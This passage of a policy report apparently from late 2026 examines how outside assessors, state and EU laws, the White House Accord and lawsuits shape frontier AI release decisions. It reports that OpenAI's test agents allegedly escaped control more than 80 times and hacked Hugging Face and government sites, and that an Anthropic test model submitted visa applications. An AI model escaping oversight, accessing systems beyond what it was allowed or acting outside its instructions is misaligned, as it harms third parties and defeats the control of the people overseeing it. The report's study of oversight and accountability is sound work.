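The critics are right about Altman's wording. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it has no obvious reason to understate it. But a limited pilot can still be useful. METR's employee found serious flaws at Anthropic in three weeks while working on only part of one system. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, considers OpenAI's pilots reasonable collaborations if they lead to better ones. The wider assessment planned for 2027 will test whether they do.

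### What happens when the auditor's client pays

Even assessors with full access may soften their findings if the company they assess can choose not to hire them again. The best experimental evidence on this comes from a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The state required certain factories to have private auditors measure their pollution, and the factories chose and paid the auditors.

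The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 factories and randomly selected 233 of them for a different system:

1. The regulator assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a factory could not reward a good result.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
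4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for fine airborne particles such as soot. Back-checks showed the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, a modest average change that came mostly from the worst polluters.

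The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment, back-checks or the new payments would each have achieved alone. It does show that better incentives for auditors can change how the companies they audit behave, as well as what the auditors report.

### What transfers to AI

An AI company also chooses its assessors and can end their access. By refusing payment, Transluce removes one source of pressure, but it still needs OpenAI's cooperation for the larger assessment it hopes to carry out in 2027. Access to secret models may matter more to a research organisation than a fee.

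Companies can benefit from choosing their assessors even if every assessor is honest. Suppose that five assessors each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If a regulator assigned one at random, the chance of a wrong clearance would be 20%. If the company could predict each assessor's verdict and choose the most lenient, the chance that at least one of them would clear the model would be:

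1 − 0.80^5 ≈ 67%

Companies can't predict an assessor's verdict very well, but they can get some idea from its past reports. If a central fund chose and paid the assessors, companies couldn't use those reports to pick a favorable one.

Randomly assigning assessors is harder in AI because few organisations have the necessary skills, and those that do specialise. Sending a team that studies models' internal workings to audit a company's security would waste the team's expertise. Assessors are also short of staff, and AI agents don't fully replace people. According to Mother Jones, Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt wrote that output from the agents that helped analyse the Hugging Face attack was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

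The greatest difference is in what the auditors measure. Engineers in Gujarat could return to a chimney, repeat the measurement and compare it with a legal limit. No such limit exists for deception by an AI model, and two competent, honest teams could disagree about the same model. It would be hard to pay assessors for accuracy when nobody knows the right answer.

Some back-checks would still work. A second team could score a random sample of the transcripts that the first team read, or try to reproduce an attack on the company's monitors. Larkfield could hide 100 known examples of sabotage in an assessor's data and count how many it found. These checks would catch careless work on specific tasks, but not a mistaken judgement about whether the model as a whole is safe.

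The factories also faced a regulator that could shut them down. A bad report from a voluntary assessor may only embarrass an AI company, so more honest reports might change its behaviour less than a factory's.

### Should assessors have a veto?

Supporters of a veto can point out that companies have released models after an outsider objected. When Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic decided for itself that later versions had solved the problem. If Apollo had held a veto, Anthropic would have had to convince it of that. A veto would also take the decision away from people who lose money by waiting.

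Inspectors in some other industries have comparable power. Charnock and colleagues note that American slaughterhouses can't process animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. But those inspectors work for the state and apply a public standard, whereas an AI assessor would often have to make a personal judgement about a danger that nobody can measure precisely.

Assessors will therefore make mistakes. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous enough to justify a delay. If an assessor vetoes 80% of these and, by mistake, 10% of the other 90, it makes eight correct vetoes and nine wrong ones, so more than half of its vetoes are errors.

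Vetoes may still be worthwhile even if some are wrong, depending on how much harm the correct ones prevent. In the earlier example, delaying a release cost Larkfield and its users $1.1 billion in total. At that rate the 17 vetoes would cost $18.7 billion, and would be worthwhile only if each of the eight correct ones prevented more than about $2.3 billion of expected harm. If assessors wrongly vetoed only 2% of acceptable models, that threshold would fall to about $1.3 billion. A veto therefore makes more sense for dangers that could kill many people than for ordinary faults, and better tests lower its cost by reducing the number of wrong vetoes.

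A veto would also give companies more reason to influence assessors, for example by offering them jobs, research funding or access to the next model. American law makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised, and AI assessors could accept similar limits. If the veto came from a voluntary contract, though, the company could refuse to renew the contract after the assessor used the veto. Assessors who expected this might save their veto for an extreme case and let lesser dangers through.

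An assessor is harder to hold to account for a veto when the decisive evidence is confidential, because outsiders can't tell whether the assessor stopped a dangerous model or misread the data. Rivals and customers might suspect favouritism, and the assessor could not fully answer them. An appeal to a small panel with access to the evidence would help, but the panel would need more of the same scarce experts.

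Executives might also treat the absence of a veto as approval. Larkfield's engineers could leave a difficult problem for the assessors to find, while the assessors assumed that the engineers had already checked it. If the model then caused harm, each group could blame the other. The company could reduce this risk by requiring its chief executive to sign her own statement that the model is safe enough, whatever the assessors decide.

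These objections are strongest when assessors have to judge whether a model is safe overall, and weaker when they can check the answer, such as whether the company completed the tests it promised or fixed a flaw that they can try to exploit again. A veto limited to such questions would leave the hardest judgements with the company, but it would prevent a launch that broke the company's own rules.

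### Powers short of a veto

Assessors can influence a release without controlling it by publishing their findings before launch, so that customers, journalists and officials can ask questions while the company can still change its plans. The UK institute's findings on Astra came out only after the model's release. Describing an unrepaired flaw could help attackers, so assessors would sometimes have to publish their conclusion first and the details later.

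A company can ignore a published report, so Charnock and colleagues would require the company to say which recommendations it accepts, when it will act on them and why it rejects the others. They propose a largely unredacted report to a government body on any concerns that the board fails to address. They expect this to be difficult while assessments remain voluntary, because companies may refuse to host assessors who can report them. The proposal also requires an official with the power to act on the report. Meanwhile, assessors should keep any legal right to act as whistleblowers.

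Larkfield could combine these powers in one contract. The assessors would deliver their findings on 18 May, two weeks before the planned launch, and the chief executive would have a week to answer each one in writing. If the assessors found her answer inadequate, the launch could not go ahead until the directors had read the findings and her reply and voted. The assessors would publish a summary before the launch, including the ratio of 2.4 and the result of any vote.

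The directors could still approve the release, but they could not later claim that nobody had told them about the trial. Larkfield could undermine the contract by hiring a more lenient team the following year, so someone other than Larkfield should choose and pay the assessors.

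## What the law requires and what courts can enforce

Larkfield could refuse to sign a contract that lets outsiders delay its launch, or decline to renew it after a bad report, but it can't opt out of a law. However, most laws on frontier AI require companies to write, explain or report something, and few say when a company must hold a model back.

The table groups the legal tools by how they affect a release decision and applies each one to Larkfield, which still plans to launch on 1 June despite the trial ratio of 2.4.

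| Legal tool | Example | What it means for Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Require a written policy | California's SB 53 | It must publish a policy but can choose the limit |
| Require the company to follow its policy | SB 53; New York's RAISE Act | It must delay if its policy still demands a delay |
| Require reasons | The EU's Code of Practice | It must explain to a regulator why the risk is acceptable |
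| Require an audit | Illinois's SB 315 | An auditor can report a broken rule, probably after the launch |
| Punish false statements | SB 53; consumer protection law | It can't claim that the trial found no effect |
| Impose liability for harm | Negligence; public nuisance | It may have to pay if someone uses the model in an attack |
| Require permission first | No such law for frontier models in the US or EU | It can't launch until a regulator agrees |

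A permission requirement takes the decision away from Larkfield. A duty to follow its own policy can also stop the launch, if the policy defines a failing result and Larkfield can't change the policy in time. The remaining tools mostly make a launch more expensive or more embarrassing, and the chief executive can decide to go ahead anyway. China comes closest to requiring permission. Since 2023, public chatbots that can influence opinion have needed a security assessment and a filing with regulators, though the assessment mainly concerns the content the chatbots produce.

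### California and New York: a policy the company writes

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover how the developer sets thresholds, protects model weights, uses outside assessors and considers its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model.

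The company must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day the model launches. It must send summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Under these duties, outsiders can compare the company's conduct with a public rule, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But SB 53 does not specify what result should count against a release. A company can also change its rule at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Larkfield's chief executive raised the limit from 2 to 2.5 on 20 May, she could launch on 1 June and publish the change as late as 19 June.

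New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of this approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Legislators in both states had earlier passed bills that would have prohibited some releases. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a similar ban, which later amendments removed. Opponents reasonably complained that no accepted test shows when a model's risk becomes unreasonable. However, the laws that replaced these bans let developers decide that for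 themselves.

### Why vaguer promises are safer

A law that binds a company only to its own policy gives the company a reason to promise little. If Larkfield had written that it "will delay any launch if the ratio reaches 2", launching on time with a ratio of 2 or more would break the law. The same launch would be legal if Larkfield had written that it "may consider further safeguards where results cause concern".

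The risk grows with the number of precise promises. If a framework contains 20 of them, and each independently has a 10% chance of being broken during the year, the company has an 88% chance of at least one violation and expects to pay up to $2 million in fines. That is far too little to stop a launch, but it may be enough to make the lawyers who draft the framework choose vaguer promises, because precise wording brings the company almost no benefit.

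The SaferAI researchers found vague commitments before SB 53 took effect, so companies had other reasons to be vague. The law also limits what a company can leave out, because its framework must address every topic on the state's list. A company that keeps its promises can still violate the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it. Still, OpenAI's governance framework omits the older policy's rule on halting development, which is what one would expect from a company that had noticed the incentive to promise less.

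Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring every framework to name at least one result that would delay a release. They could also forbid companies from changing a rule for a model already in testing.

### Audits by law

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. Under the California and New York laws, an attorney general may never learn that a company ignored its policy, and audits help with that problem. But an annual audit will usually find the breach after the launch. And if Larkfield promised only to consider further safeguards, an auditor can confirm that it kept its promise even if it added none.

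Two California measures concern auditors. SB 813 deals with independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI systems against safety standards. An early draft would have given developers certified by these bodies some protection in lawsuits, which would have given developers a reason to pay for a lenient verifier. AB 1405 is meant to create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. A register could help exclude dishonest auditors, but it does less to relieve the pressure on honest ones whose clients choose and pay them, as in Gujarat.

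### Europe's duty to justify proceeding

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models on the market before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

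The Act's Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply. Signatories commit to going ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They have to define measurable levels of risk beforehand and allow a safety margin. For each model, they send a report to the AI Office, which supervises these rules for the Commission. The report justifies the decision and describes what would undermine the justification.

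This is stricter than SB 53 because the company did not write the Code and can't quietly drop one of its requirements. Larkfield would have to explain in writing why the risk was acceptable at a ratio of 2.4, and a regulator could reject the explanation. The Commission can test a model itself, ask a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a company that refuses. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, 3% is $1.2 billion, three times what the delay would cost Larkfield.

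Larkfield would still choose its own definition of acceptable risk. The Code also doesn't require the company to wait for the AI Office to approve the report, so the model could be on sale before an official had read the report. A regulator can undo a release under the European rules, but this helps less when the danger comes from weights that anyone can download and keep.

### Protection for employees who report a danger

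Regulators can act on a hidden test result only if someone tells them. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff for reporting a reasonable belief that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's other provisions. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also tell staff who report anonymously, every month, how the company is responding, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

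The protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a bad result while doing other work may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It applies to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but the list does not include outside assessors or journalists. OpenAI's dispute with the safety researchers it dismissed in October concerned messages to an outside assessor, which this part of the law does not clearly protect.

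The EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects a wider range of workers, including contractors, and in some circumstances it protects people who go to the press.

### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

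The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and so will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board will receive the results and "ensure any issues identified are remediated", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

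That last promise is the closest the Accord comes to a release gate, because a committee that took it seriously could insist on repairs before launch. But the Accord sets no deadline for repairs and does not mention release decisions. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also names no government auditor and no common testing method. An auditor could confirm that Larkfield's monitoring worked perfectly without addressing the ratio of 2.4.

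Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can sue a company for breaking it. It may still have indirect legal force, because the signatories told the public they were "committed to doing this", and a company that publicly claims to have controls it lacks risks a lawsuit for deceiving consumers. The text also leaves room for Congress or regulators to turn its steps into law.

In October the administration took a firmer line on incidents. After Anthropic disclosed that one of its test models had submitted visa applications to the State Department, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force called incident reporting a national security obligation (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, citing Axios). The force's statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. A week later its head, Jay Clayton, still described mandatory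 reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. The force's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027, 120 days after 4 October.

### Should governments approve models before release?

The United States already has a voluntary form of government review. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, an executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of cyber abilities. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes that the order requires no licence or clearance.

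Officials presented the detailed rules to leading companies at the White House on 4 August but did not plan to publish them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the rules, drawing on people familiar with them and on other reports. They cover closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though one source said that officials had not clearly defined either term. They appear to exclude models with downloadable weights. Officials reportedly want to review each model in a form as close as possible to its launch version, and would limit how much the company's staff can use it during the review.

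The limit on staff use is unusual because few rules restrict how companies use models internally. Testing a nearly finished model shows officials what the public will get, but by then the company may have announced a release date. Because a developer can decline to take part and the government can't block a release, officials can only advise the company, even when the results are alarming.

Supporters of compulsory approval, including Amodei in his November proposal, want regulators to have the power to refuse a release. A regulator loses no sales by waiting and can draw on classified knowledge about weapons. It can also apply the same rule to every company, so a delay sends fewer customers to rivals.

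A 30-day review would cost OpenAI about $330 million in sales, at the earlier estimate of $77 million a week, unless it ran alongside the company's own tests. It would also be shorter than the two months that testers reportedly needed to find some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities. A longer review would cost more, though PBS reports that some in the industry had expected one.

Nolan found critics of the voluntary scheme on several sides. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated behind closed doors. Smaller developers and open-weight developers feared that customers would come to prefer models the government had examined. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, objected that a rulebook read only by technology companies can't protect the public. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that classified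 tests might let officials widen or narrow the review without public notice.

Most of these complaints concern secrecy and discretion, which a legislature could reduce by publishing the standard, setting a deadline and giving companies a right of appeal. A harder objection to answer is that regulators can't measure the danger either. An official who must choose between a visible delay and an uncertain disaster may reject too many models, or may approve whatever the leading companies submit because the government wants to stay ahead of China. Requiring approval therefore seems easier to justify for a narrow set of dangers that governments know how to test, such as attacks on well-defended computers, than for AI models in general.

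### Congress and the state laws

Federal law could replace the state rules before Illinois's first audits take place. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026 by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would regulate developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan's office published a summary of a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text of the revised version was still unpublished at the end of November.

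The original wording might have displaced Illinois's audits and left Larkfield with only the federal requirements. The new wording would let states keep adding requirements, but someone would have to decide which laws count as stronger. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued for a single national standard because conflicting state rules burden small firms most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year limit on state laws in a proposed federal bill, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

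The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without a statute from Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them, and in July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a statement that federal rules override conflicting state ones. Even so, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on challenges to the original (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

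Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports support in both parties for mandatory safety frameworks. But with a Republican president, the firm considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the states may move faster.

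### Liability after the harm

A company can also be sued under older laws that don't mention AI. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT's safety, and its claims included negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation (PPC Land, 2026). The state also claimed strict liability, which makes a company responsible for harm from a defective product even if it took care. It named Altman personally as a defendant. A lawsuit against an executive could affect a release decision more than a fine on the company, because the person who approves the launch would have something of his own to lose.

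Liability can hold back a risky release only if executives expect to pay for the harm, and earlier sections showed why they may expect to pay too little. Liability can also distort the review. In a negligence case, a memo recommending a delay would be strong evidence against a company that launched anyway. This would give Larkfield a reason to follow such advice, but also a reason to discourage staff from writing it down. Laws that require written assessments make it harder to keep such advice out of the record.

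### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks that OpenAI's agents carried out.

California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, in two ways. The first is that OpenAI misled customers and the public about the safety of its testing. According to the California Attorney General, the company gave assurances of strict control and constant oversight but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state also treats the agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' computers as an unfair or unlawful practice.

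California's other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights a community shares. The state says the tests endangered anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet. Besides Hugging Face, it cites access to software repositories, informational websites and foreign government databases. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* names Australian government websites as one target, where OpenAI's models allegedly reached non-public data in June.

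According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew of at most about a third of them, but the figures may not be comparable. IBTimes UK stresses that the 80 are cases the company reported, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, or OpenAI may have found them only recently. However, OpenAI had published a policy on 16 September of disclosing incidents even when it was unsure of their significance, so a court may ask why it left out the others.

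California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The state says the company answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices and make the testing safe. It also seeks the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly, the surrender of any profits from the practices, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

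OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July to understand and address misaligned behaviour. He told the Associated Press that this included detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a system for detecting when agents depart from their instructions. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him promising to keep working constructively with the attorney general. In his published remarks, he did not explain the gap between 80 and 27.

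OpenAI does not deny that its agents attacked Hugging Face. The dispute is over whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, whether its safety statements were misleading, and whether its testing was unlawful. No court has ruled on any of these questions.

### What the case could establish

A ruling for California on the first claim could make companies liable for safety statements that no AI law covers. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general must show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that the company meant to deceive or that any particular customer lost money. A blog post about secure testing could then create nearly as much legal risk as a framework published under SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI violated its internal policies, so the court may also have to decide what those policies required.

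The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents against two defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it counted one violation for each of one million Californian customers who had received a misleading statement, the total would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. A large total is possible, since a California appeals court in 2022 upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson after counting its deceptive communications about pelvic mesh implants individually.

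The nuisance claim could affect releases more directly, because a judge who found a nuisance could order OpenAI to change how it tests models. The company could not rewrite that order as it can its own framework. The legal argument is less certain, though. California courts have held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint they knew was dangerous in homes, but in 2021 a California judge rejected a nuisance claim against opioid makers because local governments had not proved that the companies' marketing caused the harm. OpenAI could argue that a few intrusions, which it says it has since guarded against, are not a continuing danger to the public.

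Even if the state wins completely, part of the problem will remain. Courts usually treat general claims such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague to deceive anyone, so companies might respond by describing their safeguards in less detail. Because the case concerns how OpenAI tested models and what it said about the tests, a ruling might not determine when a risk assessment should stop a release. If the parties settle, they may agree on useful safeguards without setting a rule for other companies.

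### The FTC inquiry

The FTC is examining similar questions at the federal level. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported in mid-October that the agency had subpoenaed both companies. Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and requests records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also intends to question senior executives under oath. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone.

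A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean the FTC has found a violation. As of early December 2026, the agency does not seem to have announced a complaint against or a settlement with either company.

The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, but it usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. More often, it negotiates an order that binds the company for up to 20 years and carries penalties for each violation. Data security orders have required companies to maintain specific protections and have outsiders assess them every two years. A similar order for an AI company could require it to complete certain tests before each launch and give the results to an FTC-approved assessor. The company would need the agency's agreement to change those terms, even if a model had just failed a test.
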